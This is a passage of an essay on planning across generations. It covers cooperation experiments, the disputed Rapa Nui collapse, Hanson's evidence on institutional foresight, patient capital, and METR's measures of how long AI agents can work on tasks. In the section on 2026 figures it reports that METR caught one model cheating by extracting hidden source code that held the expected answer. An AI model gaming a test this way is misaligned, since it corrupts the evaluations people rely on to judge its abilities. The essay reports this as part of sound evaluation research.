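Players in Hauser and colleagues' game have to deal with their contemporaries as well as the future. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*. They gave each generation 60 units, which would refill if the generation took no more than 30. A single person decided for her generation in one version, and three people decided separately in the other. Each person could earn at most nine euros in either version.

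In the first generation, 97.8 per cent of people left enough for the next when they decided alone, but only 69.9 per cent kept to their share when three people decided. If all three had to keep to their share, and each did so with that probability, the resource would survive the first generation only about a third of the time. Its actual chance was somewhat better, because some people took much less than their share and made up for others who took more.

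This is good evidence that people can value a stranger's future and still fail to protect it. It is less clear why people in groups of three took more, because Bayle and colleagues did not ask players what they expected. The players may have expected the others to be greedy, or hoped the others would make the sacrifice for them. The study also recruited its players from visitors to public science events in Montpellier, who probably cared more about protecting the environment than most people.

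Reminding people of the future can also lead them to conserve resources. Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *When money is not enough*, ran two experiments with more than 2,000 people in total. Groups of four spent ten rounds choosing whether to take a large share of a resource, a small share or none. Telling them that another group would inherit what was left, if there was enough, made them more likely to preserve the resource. A 33 per cent bonus for taking the small share did not have this effect alone, but combining the bonus with the reminder worked best. The paper also describes a 2020 study by Lohse and Waichman in which letting members of a generation punish one another reduced overuse.

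A generation that conserves a resource can't be sure the next will do the same. In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, Halali and Perez (2025) let players in the current generation commit later generations to keep cooperating. Players widely supported this even though it had a cost.

### Does foresight prevent depletion?

If people used up resources mainly because they failed to foresee the consequences, better forecasts should solve the problem. *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in a mathematical model.

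Everyone in the model lives in either a high-impact or a low-impact way. The high-impact way benefits people more while the environment is in good condition, but it damages the environment, and once conditions are poor enough the low-impact way benefits them more. Short-sighted individuals copy whichever way is more beneficial now. They react too late in both directions, so the environment keeps swinging between good and bad.

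Forecasters watch how fast the environment is changing and assume that the trend will continue. They pay a small cost to do this, and they discount future payoffs at a rate r, which here has nothing to do with the growth of whales. The mathematics turns out to be simple. A forecaster chooses as if the environment had already reached

n + (rate of change of n)/r

where n is its present condition on a scale from 0 to 1.

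Suppose r is 0.15, half the population lives in each way, and the payoffs are one set that Tilman and colleagues used. When the environment's condition, n, is 0.7, high impact yields 2.1 and low impact yields 1.05, so a short-sighted individual prefers high impact. But the environment is getting worse at a rate of 0.06. A forecaster acts as if n were already 0.7 − 0.06/0.15 = 0.3, where low impact would yield 2.45 and high impact only 0.9, so she switches to low impact while the environment is still in good condition.

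Forecasters often spread through a short-sighted population because switching early puts them in the right place when conditions change. They may fail if they are too few at the start or arrive at the wrong moment in the cycle. When they succeed, they reduce the swings in conditions, which benefits everyone. This also limits their success, since forecasting is hardly worth the effort when conditions change little. In one example, they settled at about 15 per cent of the population.

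But even if everyone forecasts, the average payoff stays below what a fixed, well-chosen mixture of the two ways of living would provide. Each forecaster predicts which way of living will give her the higher payoff, and forecasting does not make her consider the damage she does to others. Tilman and colleagues conclude that foresight can prevent the damaging cycles but that people need something else to solve the underlying problem of cooperation.

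The forecasts in this model are crude, and none of the forecasters tries to predict what other individuals will do. A more sophisticated forecaster might see the value of a deal like the one between the two fishers, but she would still need the others to keep to it.

### The disputed collapse on Rapa Nui

An explanation of why a society ruined itself first needs evidence that it did. Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is a small, remote Pacific island famous for its hundreds of giant stone statues. Polynesian settlers arrived in about the thirteenth century and found it covered in palm forest. When Dutch sailors landed in 1722, the forest was almost gone and a few thousand people lived there.

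Many writers have treated Easter Island as a warning to the world. In the best-known version, from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* (2005), the island's population had once been much larger, perhaps 15,000 or more. The islanders felled their trees for farmland, fuel and moving statues, and then suffered hunger, war and a severe fall in numbers before any European arrived. Readers could blame the collapse on indifference to the future, failure to see the danger or competition between rival clans, but all three explanations assume that it happened.

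*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, 2024) provides strong evidence that Easter Island's population did not collapse in the 1600s. The researchers sequenced DNA from 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. If most of the islanders had died in the 1600s, the survivors' descendants would have been more closely related and shared more long stretches of DNA from recent common ancestors. The researchers instead found a small founding population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off about a third of the islanders. Epidemics followed, and by 1877 only about 110 people were left.

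Fifteen genomes cannot rule out a small or brief decline, but they are hard to reconcile with the loss of most of the population. Also in 2024, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the gardens where islanders spread rocks over the soil to keep it moist and fertile. The gardens covered much less land than earlier estimates suggested and could have fed only a few thousand people. The island may therefore never have had the large population that supposedly collapsed.

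Easter Island certainly lost its forest, although rats that came with the settlers probably contributed by eating palm nuts. But the loss is weak evidence of bad planning, because the palms grew extremely slowly. In a 1998 economic model of the island, James Brander and M. Scott Taylor assumed that the forest could grow by at most about 4 per cent a decade, or 0.4 per cent a year. By Clark's rule for costless harvesting, a sole owner with a discount rate above 0.4 per cent a year would have cut down every tree, and could then have farmed the land.

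Without large trees, the islanders could no longer build big canoes for fishing far from shore. No one knows whether any of them weighed that loss against the extra farmland.

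## Whether human institutions plan across generations

People who will be alive in a century cannot bargain with anyone today, but some of today's institutions may still exist when they are born. Churches, universities and cities have lasted many lifetimes, so they could carry out plans that no individual would live to finish.

Hanson finds it puzzling that human institutions seldom seem to plan across generations. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he argues that institutions which have survived so much competition over the future should be good at shaping it. His evidence that they neglect the future comes mainly from financial returns, very large projects and the loss of family fortunes. He doesn't treat the failure to adopt a particular policy, such as limits on global warming, as strong evidence, because people disagree about such policies and may also fail to coordinate.

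### How well Hanson's evidence holds up

#### Returns on capital

Hanson's strongest evidence is that financial returns have long been well above economic growth. *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this for 16 rich countries, where wealth earned about 6 per cent a year after inflation while the economies grew by about 3 per cent. At these rates, a fund that spent nothing would grow about 18-fold relative to the economy in a century. Hanson asks why groups that want to shape the future don't buy influence this cheaply.

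One reason is risk, since the 6 per cent came mainly from shares and housing. Government bonds returned about 2.5 per cent and short-term government bills about 1 per cent, both less than growth. The 16 countries were also among the luckier ones. Russian shareholders, for example, lost everything after 1917.

High returns don't prove that people discount the future either. In a standard model of saving, the return r that persuades people to save is

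r = δ + θg

Here δ is their discount rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If r is 6 per cent and g is 2 per cent, a θ of 1 implies a discount rate of 4 per cent, but a θ of 3 implies a rate of zero. People may save little because they expect their grandchildren to be rich.

That explanation does not apply to a group that wants influence, since growth alone gives it no reason to spend more. High returns are therefore weak evidence about how patient individuals are, but better evidence that few institutions reinvest for the long run.

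Norway is an exception, although its oil fund has not yet outlasted the generation that created it. Since 1996 the government has put oil revenue into the fund, which is now worth well over $1.5 trillion. A fiscal rule limits spending from the fund to its expected real return, currently estimated at 3 per cent a year.

#### Very large projects

Hanson notes that projects that cost over a billion dollars together make up 8 per cent of world output. He argues that they usually run late and over budget, deliver less than promised and cost more than they are worth.

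Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner 2023) reports that 8.5 per cent met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. The size of the overruns varies greatly.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
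| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

These figures support Hanson's point about broken promises, but they do not show whether the projects were worth building. A railway whose expected benefits were twice its expected cost would still be worthwhile after a 39 per cent overrun. Peter Love and other critics also argue that Flyvbjerg exaggerates overruns by measuring them from early estimates, which planners make before settling the design.

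Following the physicist Freeman Dyson, Hanson argues that quick experiments beat big, slow projects. The success of solar power fits this view, because builders install thousands of identical panels and learn from each batch. Flyvbjerg, however, still recommends long preparation, followed by fast construction. He blames the problems of big projects on optimism, promoters who understate costs to win approval, and builders who start before the design is ready.

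Most of these projects take years to build, not generations. Long-range forecasts are a closer test, and Hanson believes futurists do badly even a few decades ahead. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some covering 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise can help over a generation, but only on some subjects.

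#### Family fortunes

The saying that families go from rags to riches to rags in three generations has weak support. An often-cited source is a 1987 study by John Ward of about 200 manufacturers in Illinois, in which 13 per cent of the firms lasted through a third generation of the same family. A family that sold its firm for a large sum would count as a failure.

Studies of surnames suggest that wealth lasts much longer. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, followed 18,869 people with rare surnames and found that wealth was still correlated between relatives five generations apart. They estimated that a family keeps 70 to 75 per cent of its advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, from one generation to the next. The table starts with a family that has ten times the typical wealth and compares the effect of keeping 72 per cent with that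 of keeping 40 per cent, which is nearer to what studies of parents and children usually find.

| Generations later | Family keeps 40% of its advantage | Family keeps 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times typical wealth | 5.2 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 1.02 times | 1.6 times |

Some economists doubt the higher figure, because people who share a surname may also share a region or social class that keeps them rich or poor. Still, in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) matched surnames in Florence's 1427 tax census with modern tax records and found traces of family advantage after nearly six centuries. Descendants of families near the top in 1427 are, on average, more than 10 per cent wealthier than descendants of families near the bottom.

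The evidence therefore goes against Hanson's three-generation claim but supports his wider point. A family that reinvested most of its returns would move further above the average in every generation, but even the most persistent families in these studies fall back towards it. The greatest fortunes also disappear. In *The Missing Billionaires*, Haghani and White (2023) calculate that if America's richest families of 1900 had invested in shares and spent moderately, they would now have tens of thousands of billionaire heirs. Haghani and White could not find one such heir on current rich lists.

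#### Recruitment, births and war

Hanson counts religions and ideologies as the one fairly clear exception, because they spend heavily on teaching the young, winning converts and keeping members from leaving. He adds that farming societies arguably served their long-term interests by promoting fertility and war.

Recruitment can greatly enlarge a religion. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that Christianity grew by about 40 per cent per decade in its first three centuries. At that rate, 1,000 believers in the year 40 would become 34 million by 350. But Stark attributed much of this growth to believers winning over friends and relatives, which nobody needed to plan centuries ahead. In 2025, however, the Pew Research Center reported that about three adults leave Christianity for every one who joins.

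Fertility is mostly no longer an exception. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women in more than half of all countries have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to maintain a population. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, still double in number about every 20 years, mainly because they have large families and most of their children stay Amish.

War can favour some institutions over others even when no society plans for the long term. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulated societies that fought their neighbours and copied or lost the institutions that hold large states together. The simulation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in where large states arose between 1500 BC and AD 1500, although none of the simulated societies planned ahead.

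Hanson's exceptions are therefore better evidence of long-run success than of long-run planning. The habits of a growing religion, like the custom of keeping seed, can spread whether or not anyone foresees the result.

### Three theories of neglect

Hanson offers three explanations. The first is that genes still control culture, including how much it discounts the future, so relatedness makes people halve the value of a benefit for each generation of delay. Hanson considers this a fair approximation to actual returns, and it is if we look at how far returns exceed growth. With returns of 6 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, the present value of a fixed share of the economy halves for every 24 years of delay, about a generation.

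The match may be a coincidence, since Robson and Szentes showed that relatedness does not set a single discount rate. A commenter on Hanson's post also objected that ageing explains most discounting. On this view, people give to their children because they will be old themselves by the time a long investment pays off, which would also be true of a species that reproduced asexually.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that average patience differs considerably between countries. If genes set patience, it should be similar everywhere and change slowly. *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (Galor and Özak, 2016) linked some of the differences to farming. People whose ancestors lived where crops gave a high return on the wait for harvest tend to be more patient today. This suggests that people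 can learn patience from their culture, though selection on genes could also contribute.

Hanson's second theory is that people reason badly about long plans. They are overconfident, make plans to show off, or take what they manage for others. Groups therefore learned not to trust them with long plans or large stores of wealth, and instead invested in converts, children, prestige and war, which are harder to steal or mismanage. The theory predicts that groups will neglect savings more than recruitment, and that plans will fail most often where mistakes take longest to appear. The contrast between nuclear and solar power fits the second prediction, though the two also differ in size and complexity.

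His third theory is that cultures learn slowly. They have found ways to pursue a few long-term aims but no general method for making long plans and trusting people to carry them out. If so, competence should be uneven and improve as groups discover better methods. Norway's fund looks like one such method, because its spending rule and public accounts make it harder for any one government to waste the money. *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2024) reports that long-term real interest rates have fallen since the Renaissance. The fall could reflect growing patience, but lenders may instead have become more confident of getting their money back.

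Hanson leans towards the third theory. The differences between countries are evidence against a fixed genetic rate, but the second and third theories are hard to separate, because a spending rule is partly a way to prevent bad reasoning and theft.

### Does the most patient owner win?

If competition rewards patience, short-sighted planning should eventually disappear without intervention. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey concluded that if some people discounted the future more than others, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

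Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Suppose two households live for ever, earn wages and can save but cannot borrow. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a household's satisfaction. A household with savings then plans its spending so that

next year's consumption / this year's consumption = γ(1 + r)

where γ is its discount factor and r is the return on capital.

| Return on capital | Change in consumption, γ = 0.97 | Change in consumption, γ = 0.95 |
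|---|---|---|
| 6% | +2.8% a year | +0.7% a year |
| 4% | +0.9% | −1.2% |
| 3.1% | 0 | −2.1% |

While capital is scarce and returns are high, both households save. As capital accumulates, the return falls. Once it drops below about 5.3 per cent, the impatient household starts to spend more than it earns, while the patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3.1 per cent. In the end, the patient household owns all the capital and the impatient one lives on its wages.

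If one household is slightly more patient than another, its consumption grows about eightfold relative to the other's over a century, as long as both have savings and whatever return they earn.

#### Patience with wrong beliefs

Becker's households know what their savings will earn. When investors have to predict uncertain returns, patience is not enough. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that among equally patient investors, markets favour those who predict most accurately. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, combined patience and accuracy in a single score:

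ln γ − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each possible outcome, and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. An investor whose score is lower than another investor's eventually loses almost everything.

In the example below, good and bad years are equally likely.

| Investor | γ | Believed chance of a good year | Score |
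|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and accurate | 0.97 | 50% | −0.030 |
| Patient, slightly optimistic | 0.97 | 60% | −0.051 |
| Impatient but accurate | 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| Patient, very optimistic | 0.97 | 70% | −0.118 |

If the patient investor believes that a 50 per cent chance is 60 per cent, he loses almost all of his advantage. If he believes it is 70 per cent, the impatient investor ends up with nearly all of his wealth. So if Hanson is right that people reason badly about the long run, some of those who care most about it may lose nearly everything they invest.

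The result requires that investors can bet on or insure against every possible event, and that the economy's size stays within fixed limits. When markets don't offer all these bets, an investor with wrong beliefs can survive or even win, for example because false optimism leads her to save more. In a growing economy, attitudes to risk also affect who survives.

An earlier result by Blume and Easley resembles the rule for plants in unpredictable climates. *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) models investors who all reinvest the same share of their wealth, and the one whose investments have the highest long-run growth rate wins. An investor who takes larger risks for a higher average return can lose everything to the winner. Hanson points out that real investors do not behave much like the winners in such models.

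#### Death, confiscation and other people's plans

By Becker's reasoning, the return on capital shows how patient the most patient owner is. It implies that even this owner would value a given share of the economy half as much for every 24 years they had to wait for it. It is hard to believe that nobody more patient has owned anything since 1870. More likely, something keeps such people from accumulating wealth.

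Death is one obstacle to planning across generations, because heirs may squander what a patient household has saved. Over a 30-year generation, a household with an annual discount factor (γ) of 0.97 increases its wealth about 1.9-fold relative to a household with a γ of 0.95. But if more than 46 per cent of heirs squander their inheritance, patient families as a group become poorer relative to impatient ones.

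A monastery avoids this problem, because monks have no legitimate heirs and the institution chooses its own successors. English monasteries accumulated land for centuries until, between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed all of them, about 800, and took their property.

Even a small yearly risk of confiscation can wipe out a fund meant to last for generations. Suppose a fund earns 6 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 3 per cent, and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. It has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, though if it does, it will be about 300 times as large relative to the economy. The average result is therefore a large gain, even though the fund will usually be lost. The plants that multiply quickly in good years and shrink in bad ones show the same gap between average and usual results. The risk may also grow with the fund, since a larger fortune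 is more tempting to seize.

A 40 per cent inheritance tax every 30 years takes about 1.7 per cent of wealth a year, which slows accumulation without ending it. In Becker's model, a tax whose rate rises with income can stop the patient household from owning everything. If the return is 6 per cent, a household with a γ of 0.97 stops saving once the tax on its last unit of income reaches 48 per cent. A household with a γ of 0.95 stops at 12 per cent, so it also keeps some capital.

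Governments sometimes restrict patient capital. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate until all the sons and grandsons alive at his death had died. Parliament was alarmed at how large such a fund might become, and in 1800 it limited how long a trust could reinvest its income. Thellusson's trust continued despite the new law, but by the time his heirs received the money in 1859, legal costs and poor management had used up most of the growth. In the United States, private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year, so a foundation that earns 6 per cent grows by only about 1 per cent, more slowly than the economy.

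A fund meant to last for generations still depends on its managers. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5 per cent interest, then spend part of the fund after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million. The two funds began with the same money and instructions, so much of the gap must come from what later managers did. Demand for the loans also fell as fewer young men trained as apprentices, which Franklin could hardly have foreseen.

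States are better placed than families or foundations to maintain a long-term fund, because they collect the taxes and write the laws. Their weakness is that the next government can change the fund's spending rule.

### Does anyone plan this far ahead?

Dai recently claimed that almost no one acts effectively over long horizons. Readers might think he meant to exempt effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, and rationalists, an overlapping community that tries to improve human reasoning. Many people in both groups work to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

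In *Eli's shortform feed*, Eli Tyre, a writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that many, perhaps most, of the people who seem to be steering the distant future are using it as cover to avoid accountability. Someone who tries to build a successful dating app or get 10 per cent more homes built in a city will know if the attempt fails, but people who try to reduce the risk of extinction may never find out, and can enjoy their friends' admiration in the meantime. Tyre therefore thinks most effective altruists would do better to choose narrower goals that they might achieve.

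In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson similarly observes that people who claim to take a long view mostly debate what they want and pay little attention to rivals who might stop them. He thinks they probably talk about the long term mainly to signal their values to associates.

Several people defended the larger goals in replies to Tyre. One pointed out that funders of AI safety have favoured technical work whose success is easy to judge, so researchers also face strong pressure to choose problems that are too narrow. Another argued that researchers can get feedback without waiting for the future, for example by having one person propose a way to make AI safe and another look for flaws in it. A third complained that Tyre listed suspect motives for one kind of work without properly comparing it with the alternative. People may also choose a narrow goal for bad reasons, such as wanting to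 avoid the hard problem they care about.

That last objection is a good one, because we can't tell from a person's motives whether her plan will work. Tyre's argument is more useful as a reason to ask her for evidence along the way, such as what she expects to have achieved in two years and what would make her give up.

According to another reply, people don't need a cover. Long-range strategy requires correct reasoning, and people reason badly by default without feedback, so we should expect them to fail. The reply echoed the title of a 2010 essay by Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills.

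Salamon's own explanation in *Humans are not automatically strategic* is instead that most ways of pursuing a goal are ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people strongly towards the few that work. She compares people to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, not because the child fears success. People don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, decide how to measure progress, find out how others succeeded or test methods they have never used. They mostly act from habit or impulse, or do something that merely feels related to the goal.

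Many of Salamon's examples involve no long delay. People type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing course, or train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries. A typist would notice within weeks whether a course had helped. Slow feedback therefore can't fully explain poor strategy, and faster feedback alone would not fix it. Salamon offers no measurements, but she believes people can train themselves to be more strategic.

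Dai replied to Tyre that he had never meant to exempt effective altruists or rationalists. He complained that effective altruist philosophers had until very recently ignored how AI might affect philosophy, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had made serious strategic mistakes.

Norway's fund does not refute Dai, who is thinking mainly of grand strategy, meaning strategy at the highest level. In another discussion, he distinguished this from the operational strategy needed to accomplish a concrete task. Norway's task of making temporary oil income last was fairly clear. Grand strategy includes deciding which tasks and dangers deserve attention, so a country could run an excellent fund and still be destroyed by a danger it overlooked.

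Tyre and Dai also draw different conclusions from the failures they see. Tyre is drawn towards less ambitious work. He compares some long-range goals to inventing anti-gravity, which would be immensely valuable but nobody knows how to begin. Dai wants more long-range strategy, done more tentatively. He suggests slowly building up traditions and methods, as philosophers have done over centuries, while avoiding their past overconfidence. He asks how civilisation would ever become competent at steering its future if people did less long-range strategy.

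Hanson gives some support to this view in *How Planning Helps*. He thinks people rely too much on complex plans, but argues that planning helps even when the plan is useless, because it shows the planners what to watch. Trial and error works only if people notice which differences between their attempts led to success. A city planning for floods a century ahead may get every forecast wrong and still learn that it should measure how fast the ground is sinking.

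Hanson concluded that a few people should think about AI risk early, but most of the work should wait until AI systems had caused concrete problems. That is sensible if the first serious mistakes are small enough to learn from. Dai fears mistakes that nobody will get a chance to correct, and avoiding those requires a strategy before any feedback is available.

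## How far ahead AI agents plan

How soon people will need such a strategy depends partly on how far ahead AI systems can plan. Writers on AI use "horizon" to mean the length of the tasks a system completes, how far it looks ahead before acting, or how it weighs later outcomes against sooner ones. A system that completes very long tasks may still look only a few steps ahead.

### The length of the tasks AI systems complete

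METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure, the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. METR had found that AI agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. Models at the time completed nearly all tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

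To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as quickly as they can. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

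chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the task length t at which an agent succeeds with probability p as t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80 per cent, t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The table applies the formula to an agent that succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks, using two illustrative values of β.

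| Success rate | Task length if β = 1 | Task length if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 80 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

An agent with a 12-hour horizon may therefore be highly reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. METR reports the task lengths at which agents succeed 50 and 80 per cent of the time, but not 99 per cent, because measuring that would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

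The measure describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A 50 per cent success rate is an average, and results vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed at another third.

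#### The figures for 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) extended the test to 228 tasks and estimated that the 50 per cent horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. She warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

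Cheating made the horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. In its June tests, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

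METR has since relied more on other tests. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, at tasks whose results are easy to check. It based this judgment largely on Mythos 5.2's performance in the same competition.

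Progress is harder to measure when success depends on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress on checkable tasks is still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

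#### How much the figures can bear

Other researchers have reanalysed METR's data, and their results support the trend more than the individual figures. In November a writer on the forum LessWrong adjusted the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

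Tenfold increases in the horizon do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Unlike most work, the tasks also come with complete instructions and produce results that a program can score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. The agents it tests do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

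Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. In November OpenAI reported that its agents had completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours. The tasks they completed 80 per cent of the time were much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that METR's trend implied an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

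The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a broader index of AI ability, so the exact ratio means little. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff hand over may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 per cent were impossible whatever their length, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. That would drastically shorten the 80 per cent horizon but affect the 50 per cent horizon much less. The agents have an 80 per cent horizon of 12 minutes but complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests that something other than length causes many of the failures.

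#### Why a ten-hour task need not require a ten-hour plan

METR requires the steps of a long task to depend on one another, as in debugging a complicated program where each fix reveals a new fault. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. But an agent can debug such a program by fixing each fault as it appears. If it fixes 20 faults that would each take a person half an hour, it completes a ten-hour task without planning beyond the current fault.

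Other ten-hour tasks require foresight. Someone who builds a large program may choose in the first hour how to store the data and discover in the eighth that the choice was wrong. Even in such tasks, learned estimates of how good each choice is can replace planning, as they can in chess, and an AI model has learned from far more programs than any person has read.

There is also a theoretical argument that AI systems cannot keep up a long chain of reasoning unless something interrupts it. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far, and errors can build up. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, calls the probability of the right conclusion minus that of the wrong one the model's decision advantage. If this starts at ρ₀, then after L steps it is at most

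ρ₀ × η^L

where η is a number below 1. With an η of 0.99 and a ρ₀ of 1, the limit falls below 0.5 after 69 steps.

Liao assumes that η is below 1 without deriving it. The result also applies only to a single path of reasoning with no outside checks or backtracking. An agent that runs its program and reads the error message gets an outside check, so the limit need not apply to it. Liao concludes that long reasoning needs to be split into short sections, with something to stabilise it between them. Like Barak and Edelman's example of a small risk at every step, Liao's result is a good reason to expect trouble in long tasks without feedback, but it gives little reason to expect trouble in debugging.

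### Looking ahead inside the network

Researchers can find out whether a model looks ahead by examining the network that produces its choices. For example, Leela Chess Zero searches through possible continuations, like most chess programs, but it also contains a network that can suggest a move in a single pass, without any search. The network might do this by recognising patterns, or it might work out later moves internally.

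Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether a chess-playing network looks ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They gave the network puzzles in which the best move depends on the moves that follow, and paired each puzzle with a slightly altered position that has a different solution. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into its processing of the original, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move.

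The square where the player would move on her next turn, after the opponent's reply, often mattered far more than other squares. A separate program that read the network's activity could predict that later move with 92 per cent accuracy. Prediction alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses, but the copying experiment shows that the information about the later move affected the choice of the first.

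In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found signs that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looked varied greatly with the position, as it did among the people who solved the gem puzzles.

A neural network can learn to plan without anyone building a search algorithm into it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found internal representations of the routes along which the network would push the boxes. When they altered these representations, the network changed its route accordingly.

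#### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token at a time, but researchers at Anthropic found that one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, can plan beyond the next token (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. The line it then wrote ended with "starving rabbit".

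The researchers then suppressed the representation of "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". If the model had looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, changing its activity before the line began would not have redirected the whole line.

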